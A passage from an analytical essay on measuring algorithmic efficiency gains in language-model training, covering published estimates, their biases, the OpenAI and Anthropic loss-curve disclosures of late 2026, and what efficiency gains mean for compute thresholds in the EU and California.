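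The alternative is to fit a formula that relates ability, resources and date across many models at once. This uses more of the data, but a wrong formula gives a wrong rate. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, started from the Chinchilla formula for loss and let every parameter and token become more valuable with time:

L = E + A/(N·e^(gt))^α + B/(D·e^(ht))^β

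Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and g and h are the rates at which better methods increase the value of a parameter and of a token. The other letters are constants. Because compute is proportional to N times D, the two rates add, and effective compute grows by a factor of e^(g+h) a year. For instance, if better methods double the value of a parameter every 24 months and the value of a token every 12, effective compute doubles every 8 months.

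Both methods need a release date, a measure of ability, and either the training compute or the numbers of parameters and tokens. Missing information shrinks the sample, and although Ho and colleagues collected data on more than 400 models, they had all the necessary facts for only 231.

Ho and colleagues measured ability by perplexity on Wikipedia articles and on Penn Treebank, an older collection of English text, and compared about 90 versions of the formula. Their preferred version gave an efficiency doubling time of 8.4 months, or growth by a factor of a little under 3 a year. Their conference paper gave a 90 percent interval of about 2 to 22 months, or growth by a factor of between 64 and 1.5 a year.

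The 22,000-fold gain that other researchers often quote from this study is an extrapolation. Later papers give its period as 2012–2023, which is the period the data cover, but Ho and colleagues calculated it from 2014, the date of their earliest model with known compute. They also pointed out that no two models in their data showed a gain of even 10,000-fold. They could not tell how much of the gain came from better text and how much from better use of the same text, since both reduce the number of tokens a model needs.

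### Newer estimates

Benchmarks become too easy within a few years, which makes it difficult to compare models over longer periods. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses scores from 179 models to combine 38 benchmarks into a single scale. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped function of the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. Two models tested on different benchmarks can then be compared through other models tested on both.

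To get from capability to efficiency, they used

capability = k · ln(compute) + b

where k is the benefit of more compute and b is the quality of the recipe and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). They estimated Δb at 0.297 and k at 0.168, which gives a factor of about 6.

The weak point is k, which has to be estimated from models that differ in compute but share a recipe, or improvements in the recipe will look like benefits of compute. Only three families had enough data, all of them Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. Used separately, the original LLaMA family gives a rate of 5× a year, Llama 2 gives 4× and Llama 3.1 gives 20×. The estimate for the whole industry therefore depends on twelve models from one company, and Ho and colleagues do not know why the Llama 3.1 result is so different.

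As a check, they also traced how the compute needed to reach a fixed capability fell over time. Across ten narrow ranges of capability, the median rate was about 10 times a year, but the rates ran from 2 to 400. This method can produce absurd results from small samples. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute. Compounded over a year, that rate would be a 244-million-fold gain.

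Aaron Scher applied the tracing method to models from 2023 to 2025. The rates of efficiency gain at different capability levels had a median of 16 times a year and a weighted average of about 60 times a year, with a rate of 30,000 times a year at one level.

Anson Ho, who co-led the 2024 and 2025 studies, reviewed this literature in the 2026 Epoch AI essay where he prefers the term "software progress". His best guess is that efficiency improves 10 times a year, counting post-training compute as well, with an 80 percent chance that the true rate is between 2 and 50 times. He says this guess might change from day to day.

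| Estimate | Method | Fall in compute per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Formula fitted to perplexity | About 3 times | 1.5 to 64 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Formula fitted to combined benchmarks | About 6 times | 1 to 50 |
| The same study | Tracing fixed capability | About 10 times | 2 to 400 |
| Scher, 2025 | Tracing fixed capability | 16 to 60 times | 2 to 200 |
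| Anson Ho, 2026 | Judgement from the literature | About 10 times | 2 to 50 |

The ranges differ in kind. Scher's, for example, surrounds an overall guess of 20 times a year. The higher estimates also include some effects of post-training. The 2024 study measured only how well models predict text, while newer benchmarks reward models that reason at length before answering. Researchers rarely know how much compute went into training models to reason this way. According to one estimate in the Epoch AI essay, the change to reasoning models improved results on some tests about as much as a tenfold increase in compute would have. Undisclosed pretraining details would not explain that part of the gain.

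### When laboratories differ in quality

The 2024 formula gives every developer in the same year the same quality of methods. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that this is hard to believe, since it rules out Anthropic having better algorithms than xAI. In a simplified version that considers only data, the loss follows

ln L = ln B − β·ln D − γt − βε

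where γ is the yearly improvement and ε is how far a laboratory's methods are ahead of the average for that year. The rate of progress is γ/β. Outsiders cannot observe ε, so they have to leave it out, which does no harm only if it is unrelated to D.

But developers choose D after seeing how well their methods work. If the laboratories with the best methods also use the most data, the estimated effect of data includes part of the benefit of the methods. The fit then overestimates β and so underestimates progress. The opposite happens if a leading laboratory uses less data because it needs less to stay ahead. In Whitfill's simulations, where the true rate was 45 percent a year, the estimate was 16.5 percent when the correlation between data and quality was 0.5, and 93 percent when it was −0.5.

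Some evidence suggests that the 2024 study overestimated progress. It found a β of about 0.04, while experiments that hold the method fixed give about 0.37. Taken at face value, these figures mean the study overstated the rate of progress about ninefold. Correcting for this divides the logarithm of the yearly factor by about nine, so 3 times a year would become only 1.13 times.

Whitfill calls this a first pass, because the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attributed the difference to the sizes of the models in their sample. A rate of 1.13 is also well below the joint rate of 1.57 that Patel and Han measured with public recipes and corpora, so the full correction is probably too large. Still, Anson Ho called Whitfill's point "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper.

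The 2025 method partly addresses the problem by estimating k within families of models that share a recipe, but this limited it to twelve models. Secrecy makes the trade-off worse, because the method can use a family only if its developer has disclosed enough to calculate compute.

### Llama 3.1 405B, where the count is known

Meta published both numbers needed to calculate the compute for its largest Llama 3.1 model:

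6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion = 3.8 × 10^25 FLOPs

This matches the figure in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* and is almost 50 times the compute for the largest Llama 2 model. Readers can therefore place Llama 3.1 405B on a graph of ability against compute without guessing how much compute it used.

The text itself is another matter. Meta (2024), announcing the first Llama 3 models, described more than 15 trillion tokens "collected from publicly available sources". The later paper gives shares by subject, which work out as follows:

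| Type of text | Share | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 50% | 7.8 trillion |
| Mathematics and reasoning | 25% | 3.9 trillion |
| Code | 17% | 2.7 trillion |
| Languages other than English | 8% | 1.2 trillion |

Meta says much more about how it cleaned the text than about where it came from. It wrote its own program to extract text from web pages, designed to keep formulas and code intact. It removed Markdown formatting symbols after finding that they harmed a model trained mainly on web pages. It also removed duplicates by web address, document and line, deleting any line that appeared more than six times in a batch of 30 million documents. This deleted some common but good text too, but models trained on the result did better.

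Meta trained one quality classifier to recognise pages of the kind that Wikipedia cites. It trained others on labels produced by Llama 2, and used separate ones to find mathematical reasoning and code mixed with explanation. Meta then reduced the share of subjects that are over-represented on the web, such as arts and entertainment. To choose the final proportions, it trained small models on different mixtures and used the results to predict how a large model would perform.

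An outsider could build a similar pipeline from this description but could not rebuild the corpus. The European Open Source AI Index lists the base model's data as "nowhere disclosed". "Publicly available" could also cover pirated libraries such as LibGen, which anyone can download. By contrast, anyone can inspect the pages in FineWeb, which is about the same size as the corpus.

Meta credits Llama 3's improvement over Llama 2 mainly to better and more varied data and to larger scale, because the architecture hardly changed. Outsiders can easily verify the 50-fold increase in compute, but they can't measure how much the better data contributed because they can't train a model on the old and new corpora.

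### The same calculation without a token count

Suppose a company releases a model with 100 billion active parameters without disclosing the number of training tokens. The model performs as well as an earlier one that took 4 × 10^25 FLOPs to train, slightly more than Llama 3.1 405B. An outsider might reasonably guess anything from 10 trillion to 40 trillion tokens.

| Training tokens | Compute | Inferred gain |
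|---|---|---|
| 10 trillion | 6 × 10^24 FLOPs | 6.7 |
| 15 trillion | 9 × 10^24 FLOPs | 4.4 |
| 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^25 FLOPs | 3.3 |
| 40 trillion | 2.4 × 10^25 FLOPs | 1.7 |

If the two models came out a year apart, the yearly gain could be lower than the 2024 study's factor of 3 or higher than the 2025 study's factor of 6. If the number of active parameters is also uncertain, say between 50 billion and 200 billion, the gain could be anywhere from a factor of 0.8, which would mean the newer model was less efficient, to a factor of 13.

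A fourfold range of token counts is not unusually wide. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, lists open models trained on 1 trillion to 36 trillion tokens. Among those with 3 billion parameters, the count varies from 1 trillion to 15 trillion. A smaller model can even take more compute to train than a larger one. Training Qwen3-4B on 36 trillion tokens took about 8.6 × 10^23 FLOPs, more than the 7.2 × 10^23 used to train a Llama 3 model twice its size on 15 trillion.

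The error can be much larger for mixture-of-experts models. Trinity Large has 400 billion parameters, with 13 billion active for each token, and was trained on 17 trillion tokens. The correct estimate of its training compute, based on active parameters, is 1.3 × 10^24 FLOPs. Using total parameters instead gives 4.1 × 10^25 FLOPs, about 31 times the correct figure.

An outsider could estimate a missing token count with a rule of thumb, such as Chinchilla's ratio of tokens to parameters. Meta put the compute-optimal amount of text for an 8-billion-parameter model at about 200 billion tokens, then trained its own model of that size on 75 times as many. An estimate based on the rule of thumb would leave out the extra compute, so the model would appear 75 times as efficient as it was.

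Averaging over many models removes random errors, but not errors that grow with time. If developers doubled their tokens per parameter every year while outsiders assumed a fixed ratio, the estimated rate of progress would be twice the true one. But Anthropic says public estimates of its training compute have typically been too high, and if so, its models are more efficient than they appear.

Leaving out models with unknown compute can also bias the estimate. Suppose the first model to reach some level of ability was efficient, but its developer disclosed nothing. The tracing method would start from the next model to reach that level, which may have used far more compute, and the fall in compute from there to later models would look steeper than it was. If the missing model were instead a later one that used less compute, the fall would look too shallow.

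### What the sources change even when the count is known

Training the same network on 15.6 trillion tokens takes the same compute regardless of which text is used. The results can still differ for reasons an outsider would easily mistake for a better recipe.

One reason is repetition. Meta trained Llama 3 on a corpus of about 15 trillion tokens, making roughly one pass on average. Another developer might reach the same token count with 15 passes through a corpus of 1 trillion tokens. The research on repeated text described earlier suggests that the model would learn much less from most of those later passes than from new text. To an outsider, the second developer's shortage of text would look like a poor training recipe.

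The tokenizer affects both the compute needed to process a text and the loss per token. Meta reports that Llama 3's tokenizer produces up to 15 percent fewer tokens than Llama 2's from the same text. At the full 15 percent, Llama 3's 15.6 trillion tokens contain as much text as 18.4 trillion of Llama 2's, and a network of a given size can process that text with 15 percent less compute. But each token carries more text and is harder to predict. If the total loss over a passage stays the same, a loss of 2.00 per token becomes 2.35, so the more efficient tokenizer makes the model look worse. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters or bytes instead of tokens avoids this.

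The value of better tokenizers over the whole period is uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues cite a factor of 1.68 from other research but consider it too doubtful to include in their total. Steven Byrnes, in the 2026 essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, suspects that the figure comes from comparing good practice with the "extraordinarily dumb" choice of using a tokenizer built only from English text for many languages. In the 2024 study, Ho and colleagues found that allowing for tokenizers and repeated passes left their overall rate broadly unchanged, which is reassuring for an average over hundreds of models but less so for a comparison of two.

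Distillation can have a much larger effect. Suppose the model with 100 billion active parameters took 6 × 10^24 FLOPs to train and learned largely from text generated by the earlier model, which took 4 × 10^25. Counting only the new model's training gives the gain of 6.7 in the table above. Including the earlier model's training brings the total to 4.6 × 10^25 FLOPs, and the gain disappears. Dividing the earlier model's training compute equally among five new models gives a gain of about 2.9.

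The student's training compute alone is the right figure for estimating how much compute a company needs to produce another model of the same ability. But Anson Ho notes that distillation does not by itself let a company use the same compute to train a better model than its best one, so the student's efficiency gain is weak evidence of progress at the frontier.

Ho and colleagues removed distilled models from their main 2025 analysis for this reason. Putting them back lowered the rate only from about 6× per year to about 5×. However, they could remove only the models they knew were distilled, and developers often do not disclose distillation. Ho and colleagues think that even OpenAI's o3, a frontier model in 2025, may have learned partly from GPT-4.5. They also had no figures for the amount of synthetic text in most recent models.

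Finally, a model may score well because its training data resembles the tests. A quarter of Llama 3's training tokens were mathematics and reasoning, and several of the 38 benchmarks in the 2025 study are sets of mathematics problems. Meta excluded the training sets of common benchmarks from the last phase of training, but similar material can also raise scores. The choice of tests also affects which company looks efficient. Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that used images, while some Gemini models showed the reverse. An index with more programming tests would make Anthropic's training look more efficient.

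### Does the unexplained remainder consist of secrets?

Researchers who add up the known improvements usually get less than the observational estimates. It is tempting to attribute the unexplained remainder to secret methods. The argument goes like this:

1. The compute needed to reach a given ability falls several-fold every year.
2. Published innovations account for much less than that.
3. Whatever published innovations do not explain must come from unpublished ones.
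4. Frontier developers therefore have secret methods worth roughly the difference.

The yearly fall is uncertain, with central estimates ranging from 3 to 60. Whitfill's correction or a few wrong token counts could remove much of the remainder. The bias could also be in the other direction, making the true remainder larger than the measured one, so the measured remainder is not an upper limit on the value of secrets.

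The claim that published innovations explain too little of the efficiency gain depends heavily on scale. With models small enough for their experiments, Gundlach and colleagues accounted for a gain of about 76-fold, including other papers' estimates for mixture-of-experts, better data and tokenizers. This was a factor of 290 short of 22,000. When they extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs, typical of notable models in 2023 but far below the largest, the explained gain rose to 3,360-fold and the remainder fell to 6.5, because the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute.

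A factor of 6.5 over 11 years is only about 19 percent a year. The estimate of 3,360 also leaves out data and tokenizers. If these contributed the full factors of 3 and 1.68 that Gundlach and colleagues quote, and the gains multiplied, the remainder would be about 1.3. But the extrapolation is fragile, and the range given earlier for its total would put the remainder anywhere from less than 1 to 45.

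Scale-dependence cannot explain all the efficiency gains. Anson Ho points out that models improved in the year before his essay without much growth in training compute, and an old innovation gains nothing from scale if the scale stays the same. He thinks better data are the likelier cause of that improvement. If so, secrets could explain more of the gains, because a company's best text may be private. But the secret would be a collection of documents or a way to produce them, and learning the company's learning-rate schedule would not help a rival obtain it.

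An improvement missing from a list of published innovations also does not necessarily come from a secret method. Distillation and choosing training text that resembles the benchmarks are both publicly known techniques, but a developer may not disclose that it used them for a particular model.

The way researchers choose models for these studies is another reason for doubt. The 2024 dataset could include a model only if its developer, or someone else, had reported its perplexity, parameter count and amount of training data. Most of this information came from around 200 papers. The remainder in that study was therefore measured on relatively open models. Models from the most secretive developers are largely absent, so a large secret advantage at a closed company would hardly have affected the result.

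Open recipes have also produced large gains. Byrnes uses the example of nanochat, Andrej Karpathy's public code for training a small language model. It matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, compared with about $43,000 for the original in 2019. Byrnes suggests how the 600-fold saving might break down:

| Cause | Possible factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
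| Software better fitted to the hardware | 2.5 |
| Better data | 8 |

These factors are rough guesses, and Byrnes did not check the details. Only the learning algorithms and the data reduce the number of FLOPs. Together they give a factor of 40 over seven years, or about 1.7 times a year, which is close to the rates in the public experiments. A several-fold gain therefore doesn't require undisclosed methods. The newer observational studies report much faster gains, of 6 or 10 times a year. The difference may come from post-training, distillation, gains that appear only in larger models, or private methods, and the published data do not separate these causes.

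### Byrnes's case for a small remainder

Byrnes gives the fullest argument that improvements to the learning algorithm have been modest. He accepts that the Transformer was a major advance and that the Chinchilla correction mattered. Apart from these, he credits mixture-of-experts models with a factor of about 3, five smaller changes studied by Gundlach and colleagues with less than 1.5 combined, and later or overlooked techniques with about 2. These three factors multiply to less than 10 since 2018, or around 30 percent a year.

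He puts the rest of the progress in other categories. Some innovations let models handle longer passages, which he considers important but cannot quantify. Engineers also adapt software to each new generation of chips, but these gains are limited because a chip cannot do useful work more than 100 percent of the time. Better data, including distilled text, raise benchmark scores by an amount he does not know. Other changes, such as training with human feedback, give models new abilities that are hard to express as efficiency.

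Byrnes also attributes the fast rate in the 2024 study mostly to scale-dependence. If the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM is ten times as large at 2025 scale as it was at 2018 scale, the study's method would show a further tenfold gain even if nobody had invented anything in between. This is the strongest reason not to assume that the remainder comes from a steady flow of secret discoveries.

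Byrnes assumes that developers' hyperparameters have always been close to optimal, apart from the mistake that Chinchilla corrected. This is the weakest part of his account for the question of undisclosed training details. Experiments by Bergsma and colleagues suggest that common learning-rate schedules wasted a good deal of compute in long runs, and several teams have found better settings than the usual ones for weight decay and for separate parts of the network. Byrnes says that he has never trained a language model and that he wrote the essay quickly.

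Byrnes's conclusion also conflicts with that of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year. Amodei wrote that every frontier company regularly finds "compute multipliers", often of about 1.2, sometimes of about 2 and very occasionally of about 10. Byrnes takes this to imply a total gain of at least 3,000-fold over seven years, which he finds impossible to reconcile with the public record.

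He suspects double counting. Suppose a company uses its chips at 60 percent of their capacity, then buys many more, and problems connecting them reduce this to 40 percent. Its engineers then get it back to 60. Amodei might count their work as a multiplier of 1.5, but anyone who has already counted all the new chips as extra compute would then count the same improvement twice. The estimates above are measured in FLOPs, and by that measure this work produces no gain.

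Double counting may explain part of the disagreement, but Byrnes cannot show how much, because Amodei did not list the multipliers. Amodei has seen Anthropic's private results, while Byrnes had to build his total from published papers, which would not include any multiplier Anthropic had not disclosed.

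## What the laboratories' own loss curves show

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models going back to GPT-3.5, and Anthropic published its own curve on 4 December. Companies with closed models had rarely released such figures. Unlike most benchmark scores, these figures describe a model right after pretraining, the stage that initialisation, the learning-rate schedule and the training data affect most directly. But loss also depends on compute, and OpenAI's plot does not show how much compute was used to train each model.

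### OpenAI's thirteen models

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the figures to support a proposal that developers track loss as a shared measure of progress, set common limits on it, and commit not to cross each limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. He acknowledged that the data "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand" but considered shared safety measures more urgent. Rivals can now see when OpenAI's pretraining stalled and when it started to improve again, although they cannot test their own models on OpenAI's private text.

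OpenAI tested 13 models on the same held-out text from its own codebase. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. GPT-3.5 had a perplexity of 2.7, meaning it was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens. The model with a loss of about 0.76 had a perplexity of 2.1.

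The loss fell unevenly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 was hardly better than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released almost three years earlier. The exception in between was GPT-4.5, a larger model, at about 0.876. Sustained improvement started with GPT-5.3, and GPT-6.2 was far ahead of GPT-5.2. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, OpenAI's models improved mainly through post-training and the change to reasoning models.

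OpenAI's pretraining methods may have kept improving during the flat stretch, because a company can use an efficiency gain to train a model with less compute instead of making it better. GPT-4o, for example, had a loss of about 0.904, almost the same as GPT-4's. If it took a tenth of GPT-4's compute to train, the efficiency gain would be more than tenfold, but the curve would look just as flat. OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model.

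### Why the loss fell faster in 2026

Two days after OpenAI's post, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* for METR. They fitted two straight lines to the losses by release date. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

The relation between loss and compute in Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 paper allows a very rough conversion of these slopes into growth in effective compute. If loss is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is compute, a fall of 0.022 a year from a loss of 0.9 corresponds to 1.6-fold growth a year, and a fall of 0.156 a year from 0.8 corresponds to about 49-fold. With an exponent of 0.1 instead, the two figures would be 1.3 and 7. OpenAI has not published the exponent for its own code, so we cannot work out the size of the acceleration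 in compute from the slopes alone.

The measured rate of decline also depends on the starting point. OpenAI's loss had already dropped by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the years that METR's first line covers include one sharp fall and a long plateau. By Mowshowitz's reading, GPT-5.5 only brought OpenAI back to about the level of GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. From GPT-4.5 to the mathematics model, about 20 months later, the loss fell by roughly 0.07 a year, which is three times METR's slower rate but less than half its faster one.

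In an online reply to METR in *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggests that this pattern arose because OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then solved the problem. On this account, OpenAI could then apply two years of ordinary research at once, with far more computing power than its earlier pretraining runs had used. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as the result of two years of research. The commenter estimates that five to six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2, long enough for another very large training run, which usually takes three to four months. The commenter does not claim that this explanation is definitely true, but thinks METR should have included it as the default.

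If gw is right, much of the steep fall came from improvements that OpenAI had made earlier but had not yet put into a large model. The fall should then slow once the company has used up this backlog and its spare computing power. It could instead continue if AI systems are now speeding up the research. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them. Less than a year of releases is too little to tell these explanations apart, and both could be partly right.

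The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. OpenAI admits that it had only a small amount of held-out text, and there are several other possible problems:

- **The tokenizer.** OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Without a correction, a tokenizer that makes fewer tokens from the same text could hide some improvement in 2024, but it would not explain the fall in 2026.
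- **The share of code in training.** Newer models train more on code, so they may have become better at predicting code in particular. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, mentions the amount of code in the training mix as a likely source of future gains.
- **The origin of the test text.** OpenAI's codebase may contain code written by its own models. GPT-6 Astra learned partly from the output of earlier OpenAI models, which would make such code easier for it to predict.

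Some evidence suggests that the use of code does not matter much. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov reports that the losses of 19 open-weight models agreed closely across web text, code and a mixture of other material, all from after the models' training data ended. However, these models ranged from 8 billion to a trillion parameters, and larger models tend to predict every kind of text better. A change in the training mix could therefore still have caused part of one company's improvement within a single year.

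### Anthropic's curve and its training compute

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded to OpenAI with a loss curve that runs from Claude 1 to the company's latest internal models. According to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, the lowest point on the curve is the most capable system in use inside Anthropic, which the company has not released. Outsiders therefore cannot compare that model's performance with its loss.

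The two companies' models also cannot be placed on one scale, because each company used its own text and units. Only the shapes of the curves can be compared, and only with care. Switching from loss per token to loss per byte would change every yearly slope but not the ratio between two slopes on the same curve. METR's factor of seven would therefore stay the same, but comparing 0.156 a year with a slope from another company is not very informative. The ratio could still differ on another text, since some texts leave more room for improvement.

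Kaplan's statements about compute are more informative for outsiders. He wrote that algorithmic progress has driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with under 10^26 FLOPs. Public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. Another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, disclosed the same figure that day.

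Meta used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOPs to train Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, so a Claude model just under the limit used at most 2.6 times as much compute. The best 2026 Claude models are far more capable than Llama 3.1, and extra compute can explain only a small part of the improvement.

This is good evidence that efficiency gains at the frontier have been large, but much weaker evidence about learning-rate schedules or initialisation. "Algorithmic progress" usually includes better data, and reinforcement learning and distillation can also make a model more capable. Most of the year's models also share a single upper limit on training compute, so the compute each one used is unknown. One may have taken 9 × 10^25 FLOPs and another 10^25, a ninefold difference that would change any estimate of the efficiency gain between them.

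### Equal loss, unequal ability

Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but objects to using it as a limit on development. He compares losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single number. Faisal and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) give the figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
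| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost no difference in loss, and much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show the same effect on a smaller scale, scoring 130, 133 and 140 with nearly equal losses. Loss therefore gives, in Kaplan's words, "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

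Broader evidence fits his point. The best score on the public version of the index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. OpenAI's loss was nearly flat at the time. Epoch AI notes that the acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning.

To estimate how much ability can rise without an improvement in loss, Ivanov's team fitted a formula that predicts the capability score of each of the 19 open-weight models from its loss and release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so the rise at fixed loss was 52 percent as fast, with a 95 percent interval of 35 to 75 percent. If closed models behave the same way, a limit on loss could at most roughly halve the speed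 of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether closed models do, especially if a limit left companies with no other way to improve them.

If about half of the rise in capability scores happens at constant loss, undisclosed improvements to learning-rate schedules or initialisation are unlikely to have caused that half, since they should lower the loss. Better pretraining data could still contribute, since text that resembles the benchmarks can raise scores without lowering the loss.

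Kaplan also objects that companies could manipulate the measured loss, which can change with how a developer sets up training or formats the test. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to every Z in the test text, so its loss is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. A developer could use a subtler version of this trick to stay within a limit.

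Kaplan fears that a limit on loss would push companies towards smaller pretrained models with more reinforcement learning, which may be less safe. According to Lorica, Anthropic also warns that companies could use the time to find better ways to train. If gw's account of OpenAI is correct, research might continue to accumulate under the limit, and the next permitted model could improve suddenly.

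Kaplan prefers to combine a capability score taken after post-training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent auditors inside the companies would check the figures.

### How to separate compute, recipe and data

The formula for loss from the first section can include efficiency if f·C, the effective compute, replaces C. For two models with losses L₁ and L₂ it then gives

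f₂C₂ / f₁C₁ = ((L₁ − L∞) / (L₂ − L∞))^(1/α)

OpenAI published L₁ and L₂, but an outsider also needs the lowest possible loss L∞ and the exponent α for that text to calculate the right-hand side. Even then, the result is the product of compute and efficiency, and the efficiency gain combines the effects of recipe and data.

Suppose a company's old recipe and corpus give a loss of 0.90 at 2 × 10^25 FLOPs, with L∞ = 0.50 and α = 0.1, and its next model reaches 0.78. The old loss is 0.40 above L∞ and the new one is 0.28 above it. Raising the ratio 0.40/0.28 to the power 1/α, or 10, gives about 35, so the old method would have needed 35 times as much compute to match the new model. If the new model used 3 times as much compute as the old one, the efficiency gain is about 12. If it used 20 times as much, the gain is only about 1.8, although the losses are the same in both cases.

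A wrong guess about L∞ distorts the estimate just as much. With 0.40 instead of 0.50, the factor of 35 becomes 16, and with 0.60 it becomes 165. Anyone guessing L∞ from a plot could easily be off by 0.10, but the company can estimate it from its own experiments.

To divide a gain of 12 between recipe and data, the company would have to change one at a time, as Patel and Han did with public methods. Suppose the old recipe reaches 0.84 on the new corpus at 2 × 10^25 FLOPs, and the new recipe reaches 0.86 on the old corpus. The same formula then gives a gain of 5.1 for the new data and 2.9 for the new recipe. If the gains do not change with scale, the two improvements overlap somewhat, because their product is almost 15, more than the joint gain of 12.

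At a minimum, outsiders would need these additional figures:

1. The pretraining compute of each model on the curve, with the compute for synthetic data and teacher models listed separately.
2. Each model's loss per byte on several fixed texts, so that a new tokenizer or a larger share of code cannot pass for general improvement.
3. The loss at three or more compute levels for one unchanged recipe and corpus. The formula has three unknown constants, so fewer runs would not determine them.
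4. The results of two crossed runs for each pair of generations, one with the old recipe on the new corpus and one with the new recipe on the old corpus.

The first three would separate compute from efficiency, and the fourth would divide the efficiency gain between recipe and data. To see whether gains depend on scale, a company would have to repeat the crossed runs at a second compute level. Publishing these figures would show rivals how far ahead a company's methods are and whether to look for the advantage in its data, which is more than Pachocki has been willing to disclose.

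Raschka has asked for the simplest addition, a version of OpenAI's plot with training FLOPs on the horizontal axis. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes that companies regularly publish how they allocate their compute. That would help here only if they included pretraining compute for individual models.

Nathan Calvin, whom Mowshowitz quotes, strongly suspects that the outside evaluator METR saw Anthropic's undisclosed loss figures during its October 2026 assessment, though he has no inside information. METR's access to redacted evidence did not resolve every question. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained uncertain about it.

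### What efficiency gains do to compute thresholds

Several laws use training compute to decide which models need closer oversight. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOPs, and its developer must then assess and reduce those risks. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26. Compute is a convenient criterion because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, when there is no model to test yet.

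The weakness of a compute threshold is that the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling. If efficiency improves by a factor of f a year, an ability that once took T FLOPs takes T/f^n after n years. The next table applies some of the rates discussed earlier to the EU's threshold.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Source of the rate | Compute after two years for what once took 10^25 FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
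| 1.57 | Patel and Han | 4.1 × 10^24 |
| 3 | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| 6 | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| 10 | Anson Ho's best guess | 1.0 × 10^23 |

Even at the lowest rate, a developer could train a model to the original level of ability with less than half the threshold, and at the highest rate with a hundredth of it.

A single company can improve efficiency much more than the average. The AI company Magic reports in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it matched DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a leading open-weight model, with about a fiftieth of the compute. The run used roughly 1.6 × 10^23 FLOPs, about half as much as GPT-3's pretraining, and cost about $500,000. Magic then increased the compute tenfold, for about $4 million, and got lower perplexity than every publicly available open base model. By these figures, the larger run used about a sixth of the compute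 set by the EU's threshold, so the threshold would not have drawn a regulator's attention to it. The reported gain is for pretraining and does not measure the model's abilities after post-training.

Anthropic's disclosure raises the same problem at the frontier. If its figure covers all the computation that California's law counts, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, most Claude models released in 2026 fall below the state's threshold of 10^26 FLOPs. A company that has trained even one model above the threshold is still a frontier developer under that law. But the law's requirement to publish a report with each new frontier model would not cover the company's smaller models, even those that advanced the state of the art. Anthropic publishes system cards for its models anyway. A less cooperative company could keep its training runs just below the threshold and use undisclosed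 training methods to make up the difference.

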